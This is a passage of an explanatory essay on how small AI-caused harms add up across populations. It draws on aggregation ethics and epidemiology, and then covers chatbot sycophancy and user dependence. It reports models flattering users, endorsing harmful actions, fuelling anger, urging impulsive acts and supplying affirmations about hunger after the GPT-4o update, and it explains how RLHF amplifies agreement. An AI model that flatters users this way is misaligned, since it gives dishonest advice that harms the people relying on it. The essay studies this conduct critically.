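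Limits on adding up small harms face a difficulty when cases are arranged in a series. In the first case, one person suffers terrible torture. In the second, a hundred people suffer something slightly milder. In the third, ten thousand suffer something slightly milder again, and so on until an enormous number of people each have a mosquito bite. Each stage seems worse than the one before. If "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, the mosquito bites are worse than the torture. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must either identify a step at which the larger number of people no longer makes the outcome worse, or deny that "worse than" carries over. Temkin takes the denial seriously, and admits that the way forward is "murky, at best".

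*A New Puzzle for Limited Aggregation* raises a problem for limited aggregation under uncertainty. Suppose one person on island A faces a grave harm, more people on B face a moderate harm, and a crowd on C faces a slight harm. Limited aggregation can favour B over A and C over B, because the harms in each pair are close in severity, but it favours A over C, because a slight harm is too much less severe than a grave one. A rescuer is between two of the islands but doesn't know which two, and the favoured island is always the further one. Under limited aggregation, she should make the longer trip whichever pair it is. Yet if the three pairs are equally likely, each island has a one-in-three chance of rescue whether she always goes to the nearer island or always to the further one, so the longer trip adds a stressful delay without improving anyone's chance of rescue.

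People drive to the shops for headache pills although each trip carries a tiny risk of killing someone. Over enough trips someone will die so that others can be rid of their headaches, yet hardly anyone thinks the driving should stop. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many proposed alternatives to adding up harms are adding under another name. She thinks the others work only for "a handful of oddball cases" and not for the ordinary conduct behind virtually all unintended harm. Scanlon built his theory on the idea that we must be able to justify our actions to others, but in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) he says that developing the theory may well have been a mistake.

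Fried's objection is especially strong here because asking a chatbot for advice is such ordinary conduct. But an assessor can often avoid the philosophical dispute by finding out which harms make up the small average harm. If everybody is slightly annoyed, the total may never outweigh a death. If one conversation in a million helps to end a marriage, the assessor is counting broken marriages, which few people object to.

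Parfit similarly thought it at least plausible that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit, but not at all plausible that a very small chance is no chance. If nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million daily risk of catastrophe, across many components in many reactors, a catastrophe would happen fairly soon.

### How a small shift fills the tail

A small change in everybody can also produce grave harm in a few. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained how in a 1985 paper on disease, which Marmot praises in *Economic and social determinants of disease*. Rose distinguished why one person falls ill from why a population has so much of an illness. Blood pressure varied about as much among Kenyan nomads as among London civil servants, and genes might explain much of the variation within each group. But the whole range was higher in London. A study comparing Londoners with one another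 could have missed whatever had raised blood pressure in all of them.

Rose's figures on Down's syndrome show that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. Mothers under 30 had a low risk, 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of all births and therefore 51% of the affected babies. Mothers aged 40 and over had roughly 20 to 50 times the risk, but they had only 1% of births and 13% of the affected babies.

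The same reasoning applies to a psychological trait, such as reliance on a chatbot. Suppose that the trait follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that serious trouble starts two standard deviations above the average. (A standard deviation measures how widely people typically differ.) About 2.3% of people are then in trouble. If AI use moves everyone up by 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a small effect, the line is only 1.8 standard deviations above the new average:

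share in trouble before = *P*(*Z* > 2.0) = 2.3%

share in trouble after = *P*(*Z* > 1.8) = 3.6%

Here *Z* is a person's distance from the average in standard deviations. Among 100 million people, about 1.3 million more are in trouble, an increase of more than 50%. The change in the average alone might have seemed trivial.

The calculation assumes that everyone moves by the same amount. Other patterns give very different results, even with the same average.

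| Who moves, in standard deviations | Average shift | Share in trouble | Extra people in trouble per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves up 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.6% | 1.3 million |
| A random tenth move up 0.2 | 0.02 | 2.4% | 0.13 million |
| A random tenth move up 2.0 | 0.2 | 7.0% | 4.8 million |
| Everyone below the average moves up 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.3% | None |
| A random half move up 0.2 and the rest move down 0.2 | 0 | 2.5% | 0.2 million |

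An average effect of 0.2 could therefore mean nearly five million new cases or none. In the last row, the average doesn't change, but the number of cases still rises by about 200,000 because more people start just below the line than just above it. Readers can't distinguish these patterns if an experiment reports only an average.

The calculation also assumes that the shift lasts all year. If it lasts only one week, the extra harm falls from 1.3 million person-years of trouble to about 25,000. A short shift can still do permanent damage if it leads someone to resign from a job or end a marriage.

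Finally, the line has to mark a real difference in how people fare. The 1.3 million new cases were all just below it beforehand, and each has moved by only 0.2 standard deviations. If people above the line really do lose their jobs or need hospital treatment, the increase is as serious as it looks. But if the researcher drew the line for convenience, the calculation counts 1.3 million slight changes as grave harms.

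Rose added that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing the sick with the healthy would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because smoking would no longer distinguish the two groups. The effects of a chatbot habit that everyone shared would be just as hard to detect by comparing users.

### Radiation doses and predicted deaths

Radiation experts have long multiplied very small harms by very large populations, and they advise against some uses of the result. Their measure is collective dose, the average dose multiplied by the number of people exposed. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice underlies most national rules, assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose even at low doses. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* puts the combined harm from cancer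 and inherited disease at around 5% per sievert, the unit of dose.

Natural sources deliver roughly one microsievert, a millionth of a sievert, in four hours. If a billion people each received one extra microsievert, the collective dose would be 1,000 person-sieverts, and a risk of 5% per sievert would give 50 serious cases. The ICRP advises against this kind of calculation. It calls adding up very low individual doses over long periods "inappropriate", and specifically warns against predicting cancer deaths from trivial doses.

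This advice is consistent with the assumption of proportional risk, because that assumption is a cautious basis for protecting people and nobody has measured the effect of one microsievert. Multiplying an unmeasured risk by a billion gives a precise-looking number but does not reduce the uncertainty. The true number of cases could be well below 50, or zero if such doses do no harm. An earlier ICRP report, *Low-dose Extrapolation of Radiation-related Cancer Risk* (2005), found that the evidence did not favour a universal threshold below which the risk disappears, though it could not exclude one for some tissues.

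ICRP (2021) still describes collective dose as a valuable tool for improving protection, for instance when a plant compares two ways to do a repair. The estimates for both options rest on the same assumption about risk, so the ranking may hold even if the predicted number of cancers is wrong. An assessor could also use a total for flattery to choose between two versions of a chatbot, without claiming to know how many families either one will divide.

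None of this implies that tiny doses are harmless. The ICRP's warning concerns the first premise, that each exposure does a known amount of harm, and leaves open whether real harms add up. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, discussed slight harms after the nuclear accident at Chernobyl and the toxic gas leak at Bhopal. Besides the dead and the ill, many people had suffered effects that were allegedly slight and imperceptible, and she agreed with Parfit that such effects can matter.

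### When small effects accumulate, fade or cancel

Psychologists have also argued about whether small effects matter. In 2019 David Funder and Daniel Ozer complained that their colleagues dismissed small effects too readily. They cited the example of baseball, where a player's batting skill explains only about a third of 1% of the variation in whether he gets a hit on a single turn at bat, but makes a great difference to him and his team over a season of some 550 turns.

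Suppose each conversation pushes a user in one direction by 0.02 units, where one unit is the standard deviation of the random variation between conversations. After 400 conversations, the pushes add up to 8 units (400 × 0.02). If the random variation in each conversation is independent of the others, it partly cancels out, so its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of conversations, to 20 units. The total push is then 0.4 of the random variation, which is large enough for a well-designed study to find.

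Friedrich Götz and colleagues called small effects the "indispensable foundation" of psychology. They argued that most behaviour has many causes, so honest researchers should expect each cause to have a small effect, and that journals encourage exaggeration when they demand large ones. They also pointed out that small effects can have large consequences over time or across a population.

Medical evidence offers some support. Marmot reports that in a large study of British civil servants, age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in deaths from lung cancer. Smoking mattered more than this figure suggests, since 95% of the men who died of lung cancer were smokers. The figure was low because most smokers do not die of lung cancer.

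Farid Anvari and colleagues replied that psychologists were now in danger of treating every small effect as potentially important. An effect may grow or shrink outside the laboratory, and researchers should give checkable reasons for expecting either. People get used to things, friends object, and someone who notices a bad habit may correct it. A user who has heard a companion app say "one more thing" at fifty farewells may close the app anyway.

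Anvari and colleagues have the better of this exchange where AI is concerned. The baseball example works because every hit stays on the scoreboard, and a conversation may leave nothing comparable behind. Suppose that each conversation moves a user up by 0.01 standard deviations on the trait described earlier, and that a fraction *r* of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. If *r* is below 1, the total levels off at

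0.01 ÷ (1 − *r*)

If half of the effect remains from one conversation to the next, the total shift never exceeds 0.02 standard deviations, however long the user continues, and about 110,000 more people per 100 million end up in trouble. If nine-tenths remains, the limit is 0.1 standard deviations, and about 600,000 more people per 100 million end up in trouble. If all of it remains, there is no limit, and after 100 conversations each user has moved by a full standard deviation and nearly 16% of users are in trouble instead of 2.3%. An experiment with a single conversation could not distinguish these cases, because all three begin with the same effect.

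Effects can also grow if each conversation makes the next one more influential, as with the imagined assistant that gradually learns which explanations a distrustful user accepts. Assuming a constant survival rate would then underestimate the total.

Whether opposite errors cancel out depends on what the assessor is measuring. If a chatbot makes some users too harsh towards their relatives and others too forgiving, the average attitude may stay the same, but a woman who has stopped speaking to her brother as a result is still harmed. For an outcome that depends on everyone's views together, such as an election, opposite errors may offset each other, but not if one widely used model pushes most of its users in the same direction.

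## Harm summed across people, with sycophantic advice as the example

Aggregate harm is easiest to estimate when one person's loss doesn't affect another's. Suppose a million people each ask a chatbot about a quarrel once. Many get a flattering answer, and some then handle the quarrel worse than they otherwise would have. The total harm is the sum of these individual losses, including the few cases in which flattery contributes to something grave, such as self-harm. Researchers have measured how often models flatter people and how one flattering conversation affects them, so an assessor can at least attempt to estimate the total.

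### How a model learns to flatter

A chatbot starts as a base model that has learned to continue a text. Developers first train it to imitate example answers. It then writes its own answers, which receive scores, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some of the scores come from a reward model, a second program that learns to predict which of two answers to the same question human raters will prefer. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

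Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this procedure makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Suppose raters see one answer that agrees with a mistaken user and one that corrects her, and they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. Under the usual statistical model of such choices, the agreeing answer then earns a higher reward by

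reward gap = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41

If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections earn another, training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

odds after training = odds before × *e*^(β × reward gap)

Here β is how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. With β at 4, a base model that agreed half of the time ends up agreeing about 84% of the time, so a mild preference among the raters becomes a strong tendency in the model. A base model that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to about 5%, because it would produce few agreeing answers to reward. This may help explain why quarrels are a harder case than geography, since a model can assign almost all its probability to one answer about a country's capital but rarely has enough information to do the same about who was at fault in a quarrel.

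Rewards vary from answer to answer, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can be enough to increase flattery under strong optimisation. In their computational experiments, reward gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered. Nobody has to want flattery for this to happen, because raters choose the answers that seem better to them and the developer wants answers that people like. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), as its title suggests, disputes the usual explanation, and it tests models along the whole training pipeline to see where sycophancy emerges.

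Customer preferences also give companies a reason to make chatbots sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of a chatbot, one flattering, one neutral and one that challenged them. The flattering version was the one that 54.6% most wanted to continue with, so a company that simply kept whichever version customers preferred would have kept that one. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

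### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI did something close to this in the spring of 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what went wrong. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch. The next update combined several changes, some of them meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour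 agreeable answers. Memory of earlier conversations also increased flattery in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

The update then went through the company's usual checks. Results from automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness were mostly good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which the company called a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, although colleagues had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the release process.

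So OpenAI relied on the good numbers despite a few people's unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a darker case, reported by Bloomberg, in which a tester pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

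OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". Better versions of those tests would not have helped, because the update changed how often the model flattered people who hadn't asked for it. A tester who played a terrorist would have learned whether the update gave more help with weapons, and one who asked for flattery would have got it from the old version too. To find the change, someone had to ask both versions ordinary questions and count how often each gave flattering answers.

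The A/B test did involve ordinary users, but it measured whether they liked the answers. Flattery raises that score, so the sycophancy looked like an improvement in the results.

OpenAI changed its release process in response. It added sycophancy tests and said that behavioural problems, including those of personality, deception and unreliability, could now block a launch. This would apply even when A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a rough measure or testers' impressions. OpenAI also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, it had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate reactions. The company admitted that personal advice had not been a primary focus, because people had used ChatGPT for it much less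 a year earlier.

### What one flattering conversation does to people

A study of how flattering advice affects people appeared in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used three sets of prompts:

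- 3,027 general requests for advice
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, all chosen because the community had voted that they were
- 6,560 statements describing harmful actions, such as lying about having sent a document

The models affirmed users' actions 49 percentage points more often than humans did, which most reports repeated as "49% more often." On the general requests, the human rate was 39% and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%, which is more than twice as often. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases, against 0% for humans. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

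Two features of these figures affect any estimate made by multiplying them by a number of users. The figure for Reddit is 0% because the researchers kept only posts where the community's verdict went against the writer, though some individual readers surely took the writer's side. On the other two sets, the rates leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 general requests produced a reply that counted, so an 87% rate means about 770 clear endorsements, or a quarter of all the requests. By the same calculation, a typical model clearly endorsed about a tenth of the harmful actions.

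Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum, where the forum's users had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a flattering or a critical chatbot over eight turns. All participants rated, on seven-point scales, how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

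| Experiment | People | What else varied | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel | 804 | Warm or machine-like tone | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel | 801 | Whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | Nothing | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

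The table gives the difference between people who got flattery and people who got criticism. Effects were smallest in the live chat, the setting closest to ordinary use. Judging from the published margins of error, the live-chat differences are about 0.6 standard deviations for people's belief that they were right and a small 0.26 for willingness to repair.

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattery.

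People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the AI 6% to 9% more in the first and third experiments, and were 13% more likely to say that they would return with a similar question. Neither changing the tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. People who thought the adviser was objective were affected more.

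That last result is worrying because the flattery was hard to spot. The models rarely told users outright that they were right, and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language (Stanford University, 2026). When one user had pretended to their girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, the model described this as unconventional but apparently motivated by a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

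### Compared with whom?

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in July, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the study's experiments established a causal link between how developers train models and how people behave, but questioned the comparison with humans. Meng argued that highly rated forum comments may be a poor guide to real social life, where "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng added that a less flattering AI might also seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

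In their reply to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the quarrel as their baseline because many people expect the same neutrality from an AI. They got similar results when paid online workers did the judging. They wrote that it was an open question whether friends would flatter more or less than strangers.

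The reply is a good defence of the study's claim that AI takes the user's side more often than a disinterested stranger would. It doesn't show that people get worse advice than they would without AI, since few of them would have asked a disinterested stranger.

The experiments have a related weakness, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Every participant received either endorsement or criticism, so the gap between the two groups could arise because flattery makes people stubborn, because criticism makes them sorry, or both. The researchers left out a neutral condition partly because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. If so, much of the gap may be due to the criticism, and a chatbot that took no side might leave users about as stubborn as one that flattered them.

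In a footnote, Ibrahim and colleagues, whose team includes Cheng and Lee, report a further experiment with 1,099 people that did include a neutral chatbot. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

This result doesn't contradict the *Science* paper, because the two address different questions. A man can become surer that he was right to shout at his sister without blaming her more. But the result is evidence against the simplest explanation of how flattery divides families, which is that the user comes away thinking worse of the other person.

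It also doesn't rule out a small effect. If neutral advice falls halfway between flattery and criticism, flattery accounts for about 0.13 standard deviations, half of the live-chat gap in willingness to repair. An experiment with 1,099 people in two equal groups would miss an effect of that size about two times in five. Such an effect could still matter across hundreds of millions of people if it lasted. The same team's three-week study did find small changes in how people felt about their relationships.

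### How much models flatter now

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested are old by the standards of December 2026, and the evidence about their successors is mixed.

Developers report large improvements. *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online check of company claims, confirms that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported sycophancy scores 70% to 85% lower for Claude 4.5 models than for the earlier Opus 4.1. In June 2026 Anthropic described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. It also reported slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning ones that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer can evidently overcorrect, and a chatbot that keeps asking a woman to consider her husband's feelings may serve her badly if she is right to leave him.

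Outside researchers have confirmed some of the progress. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants and an AI graded 56 20-turn conversations with two models. In the ordinary chat window, GPT-5 flattered users and reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o did.

A broader test suggests the opposite. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Губайловский from November 2026, describes how two researchers, one of them Owen Queen of Stanford, took 50 well-known quirks of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025. They gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared in the newer models, including most invented references. Three had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with the user.

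These findings can all be true, because researchers use "sycophancy" for several different things. A model may abandon a correct answer when the user objects, repeat the user's political opinions, or protect the user's self-image, and reducing one of these behaviors does not necessarily reduce the others. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) measures sycophancy about quarrels without a human baseline. The researchers give a model both sides of the same conflict and count it as moral sycophancy if the model tells each party that they did nothing wrong.

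Test results also depend on how researchers reach the model. Most use an API, a channel meant for software, while the public uses an app that may add its own instructions and filters. The conversations in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* went very differently in the two settings. Researchers at Penn State found that agreeableness rose most when a model stored a short profile of the user, so tests that start each conversation with no memory may understate how agreeable a model is with regular users.

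None of these results shows how often current models wrongly side with the people who ask them for advice, and the sum can't be calculated without that figure. It's reasonable to conclude that some recent models flatter less than GPT-4o did in April 2025, and that flattery hasn't gone away.

### From one chat to a population

Suppose, to see what a calculation would involve, that a million people a week who are in the wrong in some quarrel describe it to a chatbot. If the models side with 51% of them, as in the Reddit test, and the 25-point difference in apologies carries over from the experimental letters to real life, then

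1,000,000 × 0.51 × 0.25 = 127,500

fewer people apologise each week than if the chatbot had criticised them all. Only the 51% and the 25 points come from data, and each of them is doubtful here.

The Reddit rate comes from older models and depends on one forum's judgments of who was in the wrong. The 25-point difference was measured in an experiment, just after people read the advice. A person who feels justified then may still call her brother a few days later, after talking to her husband, and many people who intend to apologise never do. If only a tenth of the difference persists outside the experiment, the weekly total falls to 12,750.

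The number also depends on what the flattering chatbot is replacing. The 25-point difference is between a flattering chatbot and a critical one, so it is useful to a developer choosing between two such versions of a model. It is a poor measure of the effect of having chatbots at all. The difference might be far smaller if the comparison were with a neutral chatbot, and zero if it were with a loyal friend who always takes the user's side.

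A missing apology is not always a harm. In the imagined quarrels, a crowd had judged the participant to be in the wrong, but in the live chats people described their own conflicts and nobody could check who was to blame. Some of those who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. Most quarrels are also minor, and a total of 127,500 could consist largely of trivial disagreements that are forgotten within days. The assessor needs to know how many end in estrangement or divorce, and nobody followed the participants in the *Science* experiments for long enough to find out.

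The experiments still show that a single conversation can change what people intend to do, and that the effect isn't confined to an obviously vulnerable few. Cheng and colleagues controlled for age, sex, personality and familiarity with AI, and flattery remained the strongest predictor. This fits a small shift across many people better than a large shift in a handful, at least for intentions about everyday quarrels. The evidence is enough to justify choosing the less flattering of two otherwise equal models, but not to estimate how many families have broken up as a result of flattery.

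Experiments of this size are almost no help in measuring rare, severe harms. Cheng and colleagues cite incidents that people have linked to sycophantic AI, including delusions, self-harm and suicide. Even if none of their 2,405 participants came to serious harm, a standard statistical rule implies that the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 800. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, that rate would mean 625,000 people seriously harmed, while a rate of one in ten million would mean 50. An experiment with a few thousand people cannot distinguish between these rates, and researchers could not ethically expose enough people to serious harm to do so. Evidence about the most severe harms therefore has to come from records of what happens to people who already use these systems.

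## Harm that builds up in one person, with dependence as the example

The estimate for quarrels counted one flattering conversation per person, but a regular user may have hundreds. Suppose the woman who asked about her brother asks about a colleague a week later, then about her husband, and within a year she takes most of her problems to the chatbot before she mentions them to anyone else. A reviewer could read every transcript and find no single conversation that should have been stopped, but by the end of that year she may have lost touch with her friends or find it hard to make decisions without asking the chatbot.

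Dependence occurs when relying on an AI system displaces a person's own skills, judgment or human relationships. Reliance alone isn't dependence, since people rely on tools and on one another all the time and usually benefit.

### Three kinds of dependence

In emotional dependence, a person turns to the chatbot for comfort or company, misses it when it is unavailable, and has less to do with other people. One AI companion user quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Calling this addiction may go too far. A review of 12 studies, described in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026), concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the studies don't show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

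People can rely on a chatbot's advice without feeling any affection for it. Someone might find its manner irritating and still let it decide whether she should take a job. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people more eager to keep using a model, but this eagerness amounts to dependence only if the person also stops asking others or thinking the matter through.

Loss of skill is the easiest kind to test, because a researcher can take the tool away and see how well the person manages. It includes the failure to acquire a skill because the tool was there from the start.

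One kind of dependence can lead to another. Some participants in *From Reliance to Overreliance* came to depend on a chatbot for advice after it had repeatedly given them support.

Some reliance is harmless. Most adults can safely forget long division, because calculators are cheap, accurate and nearly always available. Most drivers can rely on satellite navigation, and at worst they get lost when the phone battery dies. But a mountain rescuer may have to navigate without a signal, and a child with weak arithmetic will find algebra harder even with a calculator. Losing a skill is harmful if the person will still need it to manage without the tool, notice the tool's mistakes or learn something else.

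This test works less well for friendship. A perfectly reliable navigation system could replace map-reading, but people value their friends for more than the services they provide. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Living with AI Companions* that when someone gives time and attention to an AI companion instead of family or friends, the family and friends also miss out on company and support.

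### Three weeks of flattering advice

Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks in early 2026 to test their reliance on advice. They randomly assigned each person to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it, each at least seven turns long. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o and kept no memory of earlier conversations. The researchers chose topics on which flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

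Each week, participants rated on a seven-point scale how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points narrower in the flattering group than in the neutral group, which is a small effect (Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, was 0.19). By the end, people in the flattering group were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot as to ask close friends and family.

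Participants in the flattering group were also less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (*d* = 0.20). The researchers had listed this measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others.

Of the study's four primary outcomes, only the preference for advice clearly changed. Flattery had no significant effect on how well people felt others understood them, their willingness to admit they might be wrong, or how favourably they compared themselves with the average person.

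Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because people had begun to judge others against the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, with a difference of 0.56 points. In the flattering group, the difference was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the main comparison because the researchers randomly assigned flattery but not the feeling of being understood.

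A separate experiment with 592 people suggests how a flattering chatbot might begin to displace friends. After one conversation with the chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make a particular friend, partner or relative understand their problem (*d* = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). The woman with the brother might decide not to ring her aunt because she feels she has already had that conversation.

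These effects could be an early stage of dependence, but they are not yet dependence, because the participants saw as much of other people as before. The effects were not confined to isolated people, and those on the study's main outcomes were no larger among participants with weaker social networks. Users may not protect themselves, since most people in the team's choice experiment preferred the flattering version, whichever version they tried first.

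The group with no AI could have shown whether using any chatbot for three weeks changes people's social lives. But that group completed only the first and last surveys, and the paper's main text doesn't compare it with the chatbot groups. The published results therefore don't show whether using the neutral chatbot was better or worse than using none.

### Why heavy users are lonelier

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the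 AI and problematic use.

OpenAI's summary of the first results described mixed effects, including better well-being with brief use of the voice mode and worse outcomes with prolonged daily use. The updated report found no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

Nobody assigned the participants to heavy use, so the link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely. Lonely people may have more reason to talk to a chatbot. In an invented group of 1,000 users, 200 are lonely after a bad month. Half of the lonely ones become heavy users, compared with a tenth of the rest. There are then 180 heavy users, of whom 100 (56%) are lonely, and 820 light users, of whom 100 (12%) are lonely. Heavy users are more than four times as likely to be lonely,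 although the chatbot has made nobody lonelier. Fang warned against concluding that more use necessarily causes harm, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*.

Asking about loneliness at the start of a study helps but doesn't remove the problem. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, both because of the breakup.

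Loneliness may well lead to chatbot use as well as result from it. In *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article on an app maker's website, Moen (2026) describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which chatbot use and loneliness each predicted the other. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research in which people took up AI companions because they were lonely and then grew more cut off from others.

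Zhang and colleagues also followed people for about a year. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and 439 answered again. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. This link through time with people was very small. Use that was one standard deviation more intensive was associated with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower.

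The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and well-being, so the figures can't show that chatbot use came first. Unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends before turning to a chatbot. The heaviest users at the start were also less likely to answer again. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but no correction can fully make up for losing 63% of the participants.

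*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) provides better evidence of cause. It reports a randomised trial from November with 625 people who used ChatGPT as their main AI assistant, and did so for at least 15 minutes a day. Those assigned to give up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely than those who carried on, and had more contact with people in person. Because people were assigned at random, loneliness before the trial can't explain these differences.

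However, the participants knew whether they had stopped, and people who gave up ChatGPT for a fortnight may have reported feeling better because they expected to. The trial also covered every use of an assistant, including work. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT about a spreadsheet may ask a colleague instead, which would increase her contact with people even if she had never confided in a chatbot. Still, this is the strongest sign so far that ordinary use displaces some human company.

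Chatbots are not always more habit-forming than other pastimes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found the word games had been more habit-forming.

### Skills that people stop practising

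The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, comparing the three months before AI arrived with the three months after.

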